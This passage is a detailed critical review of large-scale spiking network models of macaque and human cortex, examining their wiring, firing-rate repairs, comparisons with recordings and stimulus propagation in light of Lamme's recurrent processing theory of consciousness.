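Each connection between areas has a mean delay equal to its length divided by a transmission speed of 3.5 metres per second, so a 35-millimetre path has a mean delay of 10 milliseconds. The program draws a separate delay for each synapse, with a standard deviation of half the mean, so about two thirds of the spikes in a simultaneous volley over that path arrive between 5 and 15 milliseconds later. The model uses the same speed for feedforward and feedback connections. The 2015 version cites Girard, Hupé and Bullier, who found in 2001 that feedforward and feedback axons between V1 and V2 of the monkey conduct at similar speeds.

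The round trip takes about 20 milliseconds, plus the few milliseconds that neurons at each end need to reach threshold. In Lamme and Roelfsema's monkeys, V1 neurons responded to a square as a whole about 80 milliseconds after they first responded to line orientation, which is long enough for several round trips. Loops between neighbouring areas are faster, since a path of 7 millimetres takes 2 milliseconds each way. The longest delays between any two areas are about 25 milliseconds each way, so even that round trip would fit.

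Routes between areas can also be indirect. Schmidt and colleagues found the strongest route between each pair of areas by multiplying the connection strengths along each route, and 45% of these strongest routes passed through at least one other area. A loop that includes an indirect route takes longer, but there is still time for it.

This agreement only weakly supports the model, because any simulation with realistic distances and axon speeds would have delays of this size. The delays do show that the wiring allows feedback to arrive in time to shape V1's later response.

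### Silence and runaway firing

The first version of the wiring did not produce plausible activity. Layers 2/3 and 4 fired at reasonable rates, but in most areas the excitatory neurons of layers 5 and 6 were almost silent. Those in layer 6 averaged 0.00002 spikes per second, or about one spike per neuron every 14 hours. Most feedback axons start in layers 5 and 6, so although the model included feedback connections, they carried almost no spikes.

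Sending the quiet populations a few per cent more random spikes from outside, to raise their firing rates, tipped the whole network into a state in which most populations fired at unrealistically high rates. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) worked out why this happened and how to change the wiring to prevent it.

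They explain the problem with a single group of excitatory neurons connected to itself. At low rates, the leak drains away most of the excitation each neuron receives, and firing stays low. Above a certain rate, each spike triggers enough new spikes that the rate keeps rising. The rise stops only near 500 spikes per second, because a model neuron cannot fire again for 2 milliseconds after a spike. The group can therefore settle at either a low or a high rate, with a tipping point between them. Extra drive from outside raises the low rate, as intended, but also brings the tipping point closer to it.

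The full model has the same structure with 254 populations. If ν is the list of their average firing rates, and Φ(ν) is the list of rates the neurons would produce when they receive input at those rates, the network can stay wherever

Φ(ν) = ν

Some solutions are stable and others are tipping points. Schuecker and colleagues solved these equations numerically, which is far quicker than simulating every neuron. In their solution, the original network tipped into the high state when the drive to layer 5 rose by 0.8% and the drive to layer 6 rose by somewhat more.

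Schuecker and colleagues raised the drive, then changed the number of synapses so that the tipping point moved back to where it had been. The numbers of synapses between populations form a large table, which can be broken down into patterns called eigenmodes. At each tipping point, they changed only the pattern that moved it most. They didn't allow inhibitory connections between areas or long-range connections starting in layer 4, since anatomists find few or none of either. Four rounds changed the total number of synapses per neuron by 11.3% on average, and the network could then take 12.5% more drive to layer 5 without running away. The group also weakened inhibition. In the next simulation, the excitatory neurons of layer 5 fired at 3.0 spikes per second instead of 0.09, and those of layer 6 at 0.4.

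An average change of 11.3% is modest given the uncertainty in the data. The changes to the fractions of labelled neurons were on average smaller than the differences between individual monkeys. Inside the areas, connection probabilities changed by 9%, while results from the underlying experiments differ by about 30%. Many of the larger changes affected layer 5, where the local circuit data come from two reconstructed excitatory cells. The procedure also removed 35 of the 603 connections between areas. Of the removed connections, 83% were based on a single tracer injection, compared with 59% of connections overall.

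The first round of changes mainly weakened the loop between area 46 and the frontal eye field, the model's two frontal areas. Schuecker and colleagues suggest that this loop may be weaker than tracing indicates, but they also note that parts of the cortex outside the model might steady it in a living brain, in which case the model's wiring there is wrong. An error in this loop would matter less for Lamme's theory, which ties only report to frontal areas, than for global workspace theory. The later rounds also blurred the difference between feedforward and feedback connections. The rank correlation between the share of a connection's neurons that lie above layer 4 and the ratio of the two areas' neuron densities is −0.63 in the tracing data and −0.40 in the modified model.

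The repair also means that the model's plausible firing rates are not evidence that its wiring is right, because the wiring was adjusted to produce them. Schuecker and colleagues write that "anatomy does not uniquely determine dynamics", and they used activity to choose among wirings that the anatomy allowed. They required only that every population fire at between 0.05 and 30 spikes per second, and they did not fit the model to any recording. Only features of the model's activity that they didn't aim for can count as evidence for the wiring.

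### The factor chi

Tracers show where axons go and roughly how many there are, but not how strongly each synapse acts. Within an area, an excitatory spike in the model raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.15 millivolts on average. No comprehensive measurements existed for synapses between areas, so Schmidt and colleagues set their strength by multiplying the local strength by an adjustable factor, χ (chi). When χ is 1, synapses between areas are as strong as local ones, and the areas hardly influence each other.

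Strengthening only the synapses onto excitatory neurons would push the network towards runaway firing. For values of χ above 1, the group therefore strengthened the synapses onto inhibitory neurons by a further factor of two. An area that receives more excitation from other areas then also produces more inhibition, which limits the excitation. Mouse experiments give this some support, since inputs from other visual areas drive one common type of inhibitory neuron more strongly than they drive excitatory neurons.

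The group tried values of χ from 1 to 2.5. At 2 and above, the network eventually jumped into the runaway state, and they chose 1.9, which produced slow fluctuations without a jump during the simulation. At that value, a spike from another area raises an excitatory neuron's voltage by about 0.29 millivolts and an inhibitory neuron's by 0.57. The threshold is 15 millivolts above the resting level, so an excitatory neuron at rest would need more than fifty such spikes at once to fire.

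The 35-millimetre connection's four synapses per V1 neuron can together add about one millivolt, enough to make a neuron already near threshold fire slightly sooner but far too little to make a resting one fire. Feedback that only adjusts ongoing activity is compatible with Lamme's theory, and V1 also receives much denser feedback from nearby areas. But the effect of feedback in the model depends heavily on χ, a number that the group chose for the activity it produced. With χ = 1, the model would have the same loops, but very little activity would pass between areas.

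### What the model leaves out

The model has no thalamus, so it lacks the route by which signals from the eyes reach V1. Schmidt and colleagues left out loops between thalamus and cortex because researchers had measured them for only parts of the cortex. The model doesn't receive images in any other form either. In the standard version, its only outside input is random spikes at a constant average rate.

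Most of those random spikes stand in for neurons in the visual cortex. Nine tenths of them represent cells in the same area but outside the patch, including those that send long horizontal connections. The random spikes do not depend on the patch's activity, so this part of Lamme's recurrent processing is an open loop in the model.

The patch also has no internal map of the image. In a real V1, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the image, and an axon from V2 ends among cells that respond to a related part. In the model, every neuron in a population is equally likely to receive a given synapse. V1 neurons therefore have no receptive fields, so feedback cannot act differently on the centre and the surround. In the mice that Fişek and colleagues studied, it does.

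All synaptic currents in the model decay with a time constant of half a millisecond, so it lacks the slow NMDA currents that may matter for Lamme's theory. Synaptic strengths never change, so his argument from learning does not apply to the model. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as acetylcholine that change how large parts of the cortex respond and whose levels differ between sleep and waking. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore cannot capture changes in alertness. No setting in the model corresponds to the difference between Lamme's awake and anaesthetised monkeys.

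### Which of the five tests the wiring meets

The wiring meets the test for a closed loop, since V1 drives V2 and other simulated areas that send spikes back to it. One exception is the parietal area MDP. CoCoMac lists connections from MDP to other visual areas but none in the opposite direction, so in the model no other area affects MDP.

The code that Research Center Jülich publishes lets users open the loops between areas by replacing the connections between them with random spikes at a fixed rate for each population, or with a current that follows a preset course. The random spikes come close to the control for feedback that supplies only general excitation, but both options also replace feedforward connections, so testing feedback alone would require editing the wiring.

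The model cannot pass any of the other tests through its wiring alone. A feedforward sweep needs a stimulus, and whether returning spikes change V1's later response depends on how much the neurons fire and on χ. A later response that separates figure from background needs neurons that respond to particular parts of an image, which random connections within a population do not provide. A simulation must produce this response before cutting its feedback can show that the response depends on feedback.

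## The macaque model at rest, compared with recordings

The Jülich group did not fit the multi-area model to any recording, so it can be tested against recordings. Schmidt and colleagues tested it at rest, with no stimulus and only random spikes as input, so any larger pattern in its activity must come from the connections. They compared the model's V1 spikes with a monkey's, compared the correlations between areas with brain scans, and worked out the order in which the areas become active. Of these results, the order matters most for recurrent processing theory, because activity seemed to travel mostly from higher areas to lower ones.

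### Two stable states

When synapses between areas are as strong as local ones (χ = 1), the model is quiet and steady. Its populations average between 0.05 and 11 spikes per second, and individual neurons fire irregularly and almost independently of each other.

The repaired network still has a runaway state as well as a quiet one. Wherever Schmidt and colleagues started a simulation, it settled into one of the two, typically within about a tenth of a second. Raising χ makes it easier for the network to pass from the quiet state to the runaway one. The reason is not obvious, because the quiet state stays stable as χ rises.

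To see this, take a small change δν in the list of firing rates. One pass through the network turns it into

G δν

where G is a table of how strongly each population's rate affects every other's. The change dies out if the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. This number is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of change grows or shrinks on each pass. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the pattern would shrink to 90%, then 81%, then 73% of its original size. The factor stayed below 1 at every value of χ up to 2.1, so the quiet state recovers from small disturbances.

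Raising χ did make the model more vulnerable to large disturbances. The group started the firing-rate equations from 10,000 random sets of rates, and the higher χ was, the more of these runs ended in a state of high activity. The tipping point had moved closer to the quiet state, so a smaller fluctuation was enough to cross it.

At χ = 1.9, the network is in the metastable state. Its own fluctuations carry it close to the tipping point, usually without crossing. Activity changes slowly there because the tendency to fall back and the tendency to run away almost cancel. This produces irregular bursts that spread from area to area and last up to several seconds, even though the time constants and delays of the model's neurons and axons are at most a few tens of milliseconds. The average firing rate in this state is 14.6 spikes per second. From χ = 2 upward, the network crossed the tipping point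 at some time during the simulation.

Whether the network counts as metastable or runaway depends partly on how long it is simulated. At χ = 1.9, the value Schmidt and colleagues chose, its activity stayed low for 100 simulated seconds, or about 20 hours of computing at the speed the group reports. But *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, reports that it sometimes switched to high activity in long simulations. For χ = 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1, Schmidt and colleagues give run lengths of 50 seconds, but the list accompanying their data on G-Node, a neuroscience data repository, gives 10. It is therefore unclear how long they simulated the network at those values.

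### V1 compared with one monkey

The V1 recordings came from Chu, Chien and Hung, who had placed 64 electrodes in the V1 of a lightly anaesthetised macaque and recorded 140 neurons. Schmidt and colleagues used the 15 minutes in which the monkey saw no stimulus. They picked 140 neurons from the model's V1, in proportion to the sizes of its populations, and compared the power spectra of the two groups. A power spectrum shows how strongly the combined firing fluctuates at each frequency, so slow bursts appear as high power at the low end. The measure of mismatch is

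SSD = Σ (log P_model − log P_monkey)²

where P is the power at one frequency and the sum runs over all frequencies. The metastable network (χ = 1.9) scored 44, the network with weaker coupling (χ = 1) scored 793, and the one with stronger coupling (χ = 2.5) scored 2,180. The spread of firing rates across neurons also matched best at 1.9. With weaker coupling the model had too many almost silent neurons, and with stronger coupling too many fast ones.

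These differences are large, but part of the match comes from how the group chose χ = 1.9, which they picked because it produced slow fluctuations. The spectra at 1 and 2.5 are flat, so much of their error comes from lacking those fluctuations. Choosing 1.9 did not guarantee a close fit to the rest of the spectrum, and the fit there is good except for too much power between 20 and 40 Hz. The comparison includes only three widely spaced values of χ, so it can't show that 1.9 fits better than, for example, 1.7. All the neurons came from one animal.

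The model's firing rates are harder to judge. Schmidt and colleagues note that its average rate is not far above the spontaneous rate recorded in V1 of alert monkeys, but that recordings tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which would make the true average in V1 lower. The group later addressed the model's unrealistic firing rates with a clustered version, described in *Cortical multi-area model with joint excitatory-inhibitory clusters accounts for spiking statistics* (Pronold, Morales-Gregorio and colleagues, 2024).

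The monkey's activity also varied. Schmidt and colleagues divided the recording into ten-second intervals and classed 77 as having weak fluctuations and 15 as having strong ones. Over the whole spectrum, the model was closer to the weak intervals (a mismatch of 42, against 89 for the strong ones). Below 3 Hz it was closer to the strong intervals (3.2, against 6.8). Another group's recordings of V1 and eye movements in a monkey sitting in darkness suggest that stronger synchrony reflects drowsiness. So the slow bursts, the most distinctive feature of the metastable state, may be characteristic of drowsy cortex.

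### Correlations between areas

Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When the signals of two areas rise and fall together, neuroscientists say the areas are functionally connected, whether or not axons run between them. Schmidt and colleagues measured functional connectivity in six macaques, each scanned ten times for five minutes under light anaesthesia. For the model, they calculated the total synaptic input to each area and correlated it between areas.

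With 32 areas there are 496 pairs, so the model and the monkeys each yield a list of 496 correlations. At χ = 1.9, the correlation between these two lists was 0.44. Replacing the model's list with the number of synapses between each pair of areas gave 0.34, and using only which areas connect gave 0.20. Simulating the activity therefore adds something that the wiring diagram lacks, but the gain is modest, from about 12% of the variation between pairs to about 19%. When the group also simulated how synaptic activity changes blood flow, to better imitate the scanner's signal, the correlation dropped from 0.44 to 0.38.

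The functional connectivity of one monkey correlated with that of another at 0.31 on average. The model correlated with individual monkeys at 0.39, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that it has reached the upper limit set by differences between animals. This is too generous. Suppose each monkey's functional connectivity consists of a pattern common to all monkeys plus noise of its own. Two monkeys then correlate weakly because both are noisy, but a perfect copy of the common pattern has no noise. It would correlate with each monkey at about 0.56, the square root of 0.31, and with the average of six monkeys, where much of the noise cancels, at about 0.85. On this assumption, the model captures a real part of the common pattern but is well short of the limit.

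The simulation also misses some large features. In both the scans and the simulation, the areas form two groups whose members fluctuate together, but many areas belong to a different group in the simulation than in the scans. The simulated frontal areas are more loosely tied to the rest of the network than they are in the monkeys.

The main difficulty for recurrent processing theory is that these correlations have no direction. The group measured them without a time lag, so two areas can be equally correlated whether the higher one drives the lower, the lower drives the higher, or a third area drives both. Agreement with the scans improved as χ rose, until runaway firing worsened it at χ = 2 and above. But χ strengthens feedforward and feedback synapses together, so the improvement can't be attributed to feedback.

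### How the group put the areas in order

The claim that activity travels "mainly in the feedback direction" comes from a separate analysis of timing. For each pair of areas, Schmidt and colleagues compared the two firing rates while shifting one of them by up to 100 milliseconds either way. The shift at which the rates were most strongly related, positively or negatively, became the lag between the two areas. They then gave each area a place in a single order, chosen to keep the deviations

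f(A, B) = h(A) − h(B) − τ

as small as possible over all pairs. Here h(A) and h(B) are the places of areas A and B, and τ is the measured lag between them.

A single ordering of areas can't always match the lag between every pair. Suppose area A leads B by 4 milliseconds and B leads C by 4, but C leads A by 2. The best compromise is the order A, B, C, which contradicts the lag between C and A. In the model, the fitted order contradicted 196 of the 496 pairs, or about 40%. With randomly shuffled lags, the number was 230 ± 12, or about 46%. The model's order is almost three standard deviations better than chance, so the activity has some consistent direction. The first and second halves of the simulation gave much the same order, which is further evidence that it isn't due to chance.

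Parietal and temporal areas come early in this order, and the early visual areas come late. Schmidt and colleagues describe the flow as feedback because parietal areas are above V1 in the visual hierarchy. The count of 196 measures only how well a single order fits the lags, not how well that order matches the hierarchy. The match is imperfect. Frontal areas are usually placed near the top of the hierarchy, so they should come early if activity simply ran downwards, but the two frontal areas also come last. A peak of activity in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, tends to precede a dip in frontal activity, and the method counts a dip as a response.

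### Why layer 5 favours feedback

The direction in which activity spreads through the model depends on both the number of synapses and how often the neurons at their source fire. On average, neurons receive more feedforward synapses than feedback ones. But in the metastable state, and especially during bursts, the excitatory neurons of layer 5, a main source of feedback, are much more active than those of layer 2/3, the main source of feedforward connections.

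Suppose a neuron has 100 feedforward synapses from cells that fire twice per second and 60 feedback synapses from cells that fire ten times per second. It would receive 200 feedforward spikes and 600 feedback spikes per second, even though it has more feedforward synapses.

This makes the direction of flow depend on layer 5, which was almost silent until the group corrected the wiring. If layer 5 is less active at rest in real cortex than in the simulation, the real flow could be quite different. The paper's second explanation depends less on a single layer. The parietal areas are the least stable in the network, so fluctuations grow there most easily and spread outwards. When the group analysed each area in isolation, the areas' stability didn't follow the order of activation, so the difference in stability must arise from the connections between areas.

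Timing can mislead, since one area may lead another only because a third area reaches it sooner. The group therefore also tested for influence with Granger causality. They asked whether one population's firing over the previous 25 milliseconds improved a prediction of another's firing, once the other connected populations had been taken into account. A third of the connections within areas passed, but only about 4% of those between areas. At the threshold they used, up to 5% of connections with no influence could pass by chance, so the 4% alone is weak evidence. However, the connections that passed had more synapses than average, which would be unlikely if they were all false positives. Layer 5 was again the main source in the feedback direction. Most connections between areas, in either direction, had no detectable influence of their own on the resting network.

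### Imagery and sleep

Activity also flows in this direction in living brains. Schmidt and colleagues cite scalp recordings in which activity during visual imagery runs from parietal to occipital areas, and sleep studies in which slow waves travel from higher areas to lower ones. In *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery*, Dijkstra, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2020) later reported direct evidence in people that imagery reverses the flow of perception. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. In their account, abstract representations in higher areas may serve to construct sensory ones in lower areas during imagery.

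Comparing the resting model with mental imagery or deep sleep is reasonable as far as the direction of activity goes, because neither the model nor a brain without visual input has a feedforward sweep to push activity upwards. But the two comparisons suggest opposite things about consciousness. People who imagine a face experience something like seeing it, while people woken from deep sleep often report nothing. If activity runs downwards in both cases, its direction can't explain the difference. *Large-scale spiking network models of primate cortex as research platforms* (van Albada, Morales-Gregorio and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of human sleep for feedback propagation in its list of findings that the model reproduces.

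### Feedback without anything to feed back

The resting model receives no image, so it has no feedforward sweep and no early response for feedback to change. Recurrent processing in Lamme's sense therefore cannot begin. A burst that starts in a parietal area and reaches V1 is not a response to anything V1 detected. V1 may well have helped to cause some of the spikes in the burst, because the areas are connected in loops, but those spikes originate in random input and the network's instability.

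Dreams and mental images occur without a stimulus, and a theory of consciousness ought to cover them, so a defender of the model could fairly object to making a stimulus an absolute requirement. Even without that requirement, the model would lack the neurons that represent something during imagery. When a person imagines a face, cells that prefer faces can drive cells that prefer particular edges and colours. In the randomly wired model, no cell prefers faces or edges, so a burst in a higher area carries no content to lower areas. Schmidt and colleagues write that such random connections are "unlikely to suffice for the brain to perform its computations". Their introduction cites a review by Lamme, but only for the general point that cortical processing involves many interacting areas, and they make no claim about consciousness.

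The recordings are also a problem because the V1 data and the scans both came from lightly anaesthetised monkeys. The scans were made under isoflurane, which largely removed late figure-ground activity in the experiment by Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse. The doses may not be comparable, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a low dose has only mild effects on the scanner's signal. Even so, a close match to these recordings would show that the model resembles a cortex in which, by Lamme's evidence, recurrent processing may be weak or absent.

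### A model of human cortex with awake comparison data

Pronold and colleagues compared their human model with brain scans of awake people, which avoids the problem of anaesthesia, at least for the scans. The model follows the macaque design, with one square millimetre of cortex for each of 34 areas, but covers a whole hemisphere, not only the visual areas. It has 3.47 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. Because nobody can inject tracers into human brains, the group estimated the connections between areas from diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that follows bundles of axons, and borrowed rules from the macaque for the layers where connections start and end. The input is again random spikes. The scans came from 19 people who lay with their eyes closed and let their minds wander. The group also compared the model with recordings of 767 neurons from the medial frontal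 cortex of 13 epilepsy patients, taken in the two seconds before a stimulus appeared.

With equally strong synapses within and between areas, the human model was steady and its areas were hardly correlated, as in the macaque model at χ = 1. The irregularity of its spikes matched that of the patients' neurons only when the group made synapses between areas much stronger, and they chose χ = 2.5. At that value, two measures of how well the simulated functional connectivity matched the scans changed in opposite directions. The correlation between simulated and scanned connectivity had risen from 0.37 to 0.47 as χ increased, but at 2.5 it fell abruptly to 0.33, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. The second measure, which also takes account of how strong the correlations are, rose at the same point from about 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.59 between people. Strong connections between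 areas therefore seem necessary in both species' models, but the exact strength depends on which data the modeller most wants to match.

Parietal areas again led the occipital ones, but this time the occipital areas came before the temporal ones. In the version with χ = 2.5, most populations of the primary visual area (V1) fire at high rates, which makes it a doubtful model of V1 in particular. The group also ran the model twice with the same random numbers, forcing one layer 4 neuron in V1 to fire a single extra spike in one of the runs. Within 50 milliseconds, the two runs differed in every area of the hemisphere. Responses to a real image spread through macaque cortex about as fast, but the group recorded only whether any spike in a population had appeared or gone missing. Pronold and colleagues expect the pattern of changed spikes to vary from trial to trial, because the network is sensitive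 to small disturbances and its input is random. A modeller has to stimulate many neurons at once to find out whether activity from V1 can travel up the hierarchy as a recognisable response.

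## Stimulating the macaque models

At rest, the multi-area model has no early response for returning spikes to change, so the next step is to give it a stimulus. But in a network with many loops, a signal that enters at V1 can die out before it reaches the next area, or grow until the neurons fire as fast as they can. The Jülich group and a group at New York University have each found a way to get a signal through a spiking model of macaque cortex. Neither has reported how spikes returning from higher areas change V1's later response.

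### A pulse that stopped at V1

Pronold and colleagues, whose preprint introduces the clustered model, first stimulated the original model in its metastable state. Each outside synapse in the model normally delivers 10 random spikes per second. To imitate a stimulus, they sent random spikes at 30 per second through the same connections to all of V1 for 200 milliseconds. They delivered 100 of these pulses, one per second, and averaged the firing in V1 and V2.

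They could not detect any response in V2, even though most of V2's input from other areas comes from V1. V1's response varied greatly from one pulse to the next. Averaging over 100 repetitions reduces random variation about tenfold, so any response in V2 must have been small compared with the network's fluctuations.

In the same simulations, some areas fired at unrealistic rates. The network averaged 14.6 spikes per second, but one group of neurons in the parietal area MIP fired at around 300, and many neurons in areas DP, MT, LIP and 7a fired well above 100. In 7a and DP, the excitatory neurons of layer 5 seemed to fire excessively while those of layer 6 stayed silent. This weakens one result from the resting model, in which the flow of activity from parietal areas towards V1 relied on active layer 5 neurons. Because 7a and DP are both parietal areas, some of that flow may come from unrealistic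 firing rates.

### Fifty clusters in every area

To fix this, the group divided each area into 50 clusters of equal size. Each cluster spans all the layers and has its own excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each one. A V1 cluster contains about 4,000 neurons. The group kept the number of synapses between any two populations the same, but strengthened synapses within a cluster and weakened those between clusters of the same area.

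They then applied the same rule between areas. Each cluster in V1 has one matching cluster in V2, one in V4, and so on through the network. They strengthened synapses between matching clusters as if the two were a single cluster, and weakened all other synapses between areas.

With Q clusters, the factors for synapses from excitatory to excitatory neurons are

J₊ = 0.3 × Q

J₋ = (Q − J₊) / (Q − 1)

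where J₊ applies within a cluster or between matching ones, and J₋ applies everywhere else. For Q = 50, J₊ is 15 and J₋ is 35/49, or about 0.71. An average excitatory neuron receives one fiftieth of its excitatory synapses from its own cluster. Those synapses are 15 times as strong as before, and the other 49 fiftieths are 0.71 times as strong, so the total stays the same (15 + 49 × 0.71 ≈ 50). But 2% of the synapses now supply 30% of the excitation.

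Connections that involve inhibitory neurons change in a similar way but slightly less, by a factor of 1 + ¾ × (15 − 1), or 11.5, within a cluster and about 0.79 between clusters. Strengthening inhibition along with excitation prevents activity in a cluster from growing uncontrollably. Strengthening it slightly less than excitation lets a cluster stay active for a while after it is activated.

These are large changes for individual synapses. In the original model, a resting neuron needed more than fifty simultaneous spikes from other areas to fire. In the clustered model, a spike from a matching cluster raises an excitatory neuron's voltage by about 4.5 millivolts, so four simultaneous spikes are enough.

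Experiments support clustering within an area. In the visual system, groups of interconnected excitatory neurons are more common than random connections would produce, and neurons in such groups receive similar visual input. In the mouse visual cortex, pairs of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that connect in both directions tend to have synapses of matching strength. The model also assumes that clusters are matched across areas, but Pronold and colleagues cite no comparable measurements for this.

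### Up and down the hierarchy

The group sent the same pulse to a single V1 cluster. The matching V2 cluster soon responded clearly, and responses in both areas varied less from pulse to pulse than in the original model. The other 49 V1 clusters kept firing at low rates, slightly lower than before the pulse.

The response then spread to every area except MDP, which receives no connections from the rest of the model. Early visual areas responded first, along with areas of the dorsal stream, which runs towards the parietal cortex and processes motion and position. Areas of the ventral stream, which runs into the temporal cortex and processes object identity, responded next, along with areas that combine several senses. The frontal areas responded last. Responses generally weakened with distance. The average rate reached roughly 90 spikes per second in the stimulated cluster and just under 50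 in its V2 counterpart, but only about 5 or 6 in the two frontal areas.

To compare this timing with recordings, the group needed a rule for deciding when a neuron had responded. They used a method that measures how improbable a run of spikes would be if the neuron were firing at random at its usual rate. If that rate is r, the probability of at least n spikes in a time T is

P = e^(−rT) × Σ (rT)^i / i!

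with the sum running from i = n upwards. For example, a neuron that averages 5 spikes per second would fire 0.25 spikes in 50 milliseconds. The probability that it fires four or more in that time is about 1 in 7,500, so such a run probably reflects the stimulus. The group counted a neuron as responsive if it showed a clear response in at least 60% of trials. They defined an area's latency as the time by which half of the neurons in its cluster had responded.

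Latencies in monkeys are measured from when an image appears, but those in the model are measured from when the pulse enters V1, so the group subtracted V1's latency from the monkey measurements. The model agreed well with recordings from V2, V4 and the temporal area TF, and, on average, with those from an area further forward in the temporal lobe. All the other areas they tested responded later in the model than in monkeys. In five areas, including the frontal eye field and MT, the group had to loosen the criterion for a response because the original one missed most responses.

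Areas also respond in a different order in the clustered model than in monkeys. *Combining Structural Connectivity and Response Latencies to Model the Structure* replots recordings that Schmolesky and colleagues made in anaesthetised macaques. In those recordings, the frontal eye field responds at about the same time as V3, MT and MST, and its latencies overlap considerably with those of V1. In the clustered model, it is among the last areas to respond. Pronold and colleagues suggest that the real brain may have a shortcut through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that connects to most visual areas and that the model lacks. The late response matters for recurrent processing theory because the model will underestimate how soon feedback from the frontal eye field could reach V1.

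The group also ran the experiment in reverse, sending a pulse to one cluster in the frontal eye field. The other frontal area responded first, then the areas that combine several senses, the ventral stream, the dorsal stream, and finally the early visual areas. The matching V1 cluster reached only about 4 spikes per second. The relation between distance and response time was weaker than in the upward direction.

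This result shows that a signal can travel from the top of the model to V1, which nobody had shown for the original version. But the modeller supplied the signal at the top, whereas when the brain processes an image, V1's own first response would trigger the feedback. The experiment is therefore more like mental imagery than image processing.

### Variability and the cost of the clusters

The responses of cortical neurons vary less from trial to trial after a stimulus appears. Neuroscientists measure this variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count across trials divided by its mean. A neuron that fires four spikes on average with a variance of eight has a Fano factor of 2. Churchland and colleagues found in 2010 that the Fano factor falls after a stimulus in many areas of the monkey brain.

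Pronold and colleagues applied a 400-millisecond pulse to V1 fifty times in each model. In the original model, the Fano factor in V1 rose sharply when the pulse began, the opposite of what happens in monkeys. It did not change in the other areas, where it was several times higher than in the recordings. In the clustered model, the Fano factor fell in V1, V4, LIP and MT, though less sharply than in monkeys. It also stayed low throughout the pulse, while in the recordings it started to rise again. The group thinks neurons that adapt to continued input would correct this.

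The fall in variability is good evidence that the stimulus takes control of the network's activity, but it isn't evidence of the kind of processing Lamme links to consciousness, because the V1 recordings used for comparison came from an anaesthetised monkey.

Clustering worsened the match to the lightly anaesthetised monkey in other ways. It removed the slow bursts that the original model shared with that monkey, left V1 with an almost flat power spectrum, and made the distribution of firing rates in V1 fit less well. Pronold and colleagues suggest that the clustered model may be closer to an awake brain. New recordings from resting monkeys, which were free to look around and to open or close their eyes, give this some support. In most of the recordings, the clustered model reproduced the irregularity of individual neurons better than the original did, above all in the parietal areas 7a and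 DP. The upper layers of V4 were the main exception. But the flat spectrum is weak evidence for wakefulness, because a network can lack slow rhythms for many reasons.

### How much the matching contributes

The signal may reach V2 because the clusters amplify it or because the matched synapses carry it there, but the matched synapses don't seem to be the whole explanation. In the original model, the pulse went to all of V1, so a V2 neuron could receive extra spikes through every synapse it had from V1. In the clustered model, the pulse went to only one V1 cluster, which supplies 30% of the excitation that a matching V2 neuron gets from V1. If the stimulated neurons fired at similar rates in both models, V2 received less direct input from them in the clustered model, yet it responded only in that model.

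The difference probably comes from how V2 responds after the spikes arrive. In the original V2, extra excitation spreads evenly over the area and reaches inhibitory neurons through synapses twice as strong as those onto excitatory neurons, so inhibition can cancel it. In the clustered V2, the excitation is concentrated on one fiftieth of the neurons, which excite each other strongly and suppress the other clusters.

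The matching still matters because it delivers the excitation to one cluster instead of all fifty. If V1's axons spread evenly over V2, each cluster there would receive the same small excitation and none would gain an advantage. The decisive control would keep the clusters inside each area and restore ordinary synapses between areas. Pronold and colleagues report no such run, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

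A biological argument for something like matching is that the real connections between V1 and V2 preserve the layout of the image. Earlier work on spiking networks also found that this kind of orderly wiring is important for a signal to travel through several stages.

However, matching clusters one-to-one across all the areas is much simpler than real wiring. Neurons in higher areas respond to larger parts of an image and to combinations of features, so they must gather input from many different places in V1. In the clustered model, a temporal cluster receives input mainly from a single V1 cluster. The model can transmit activity from cluster 17, but its wiring cannot combine the activity of clusters 17 and 18 to represent a shape.

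### Why feedback threatens a travelling signal

Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, studied the same problem in a simpler network. They started with a model of 29 macaque areas, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, that used average firing rates instead of spikes. The connection strengths between areas came from tracer experiments. They gave V1 a 250-millisecond pulse and measured the response in area 24c, at the top of the model's hierarchy.

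The result depended on the strength of the excitation between areas. With this parameter set to 34, the signal was about 10,000 times weaker by the time it reached 24c. At 36, firing rates in both areas grew exponentially, and no setting in between was usable. When Joglekar and colleagues removed the feedback connections, the response in 24c instead grew smoothly as the excitation increased.

The reason is that a loop can amplify its own output. Suppose a signal travels from V1 to V2 and back, and each round trip multiplies it by g. The activity in V1 then adds up to

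1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

With g at 0.8 the total is 5, and at 0.95 it is 20. At 1 or above, the sum grows without bound. In a chain without feedback, the signal passes through each area only once, so the total may be too large or too small, but it is always finite. The problem is worse in real cortex because its areas are so unequally connected that excitation strong enough to reach the weakly connected ones can push the strongly connected ones past the threshold. Removing the feedback would be unrealistic, since about half of the connections between areas are feedback.

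### Balanced amplification

Joglekar and colleagues solved the problem by adapting an idea that Murphy and Miller published in 2009 for a single local circuit. The circuit has an excitatory rate E and an inhibitory rate I, which change according to

τ dE/dt = −E + a E − b I

τ dI/dt = −I + c E − d I

where a is the strength with which excitatory neurons excite each other, b is the strength of the inhibition they receive, c is the strength with which they drive the inhibitory neurons, and d is the strength with which inhibitory neurons inhibit each other. These equations hold as long as the total input to each population is positive.

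Joglekar and colleagues use a = 6, b = 6.7, c = 4.29 and d = 4.71 for a circuit with strong amplification. If a brief input sets E to 1 while I is still 0, excitation grows quickly because nothing opposes it at first. It also drives the inhibitory neurons, which then push it back down. Solving the equations shows that E peaks at about 5.5 after a little more than two time constants and then falls back to zero. With the weaker values a = 4.45 and b = 4.7, the peak is only about 2.2. Raising a to 6 while leaving b at 4.7 would make the activity grow without limit. Strong excitation is therefore safe and useful if inhibition is strong enough to restrain it.

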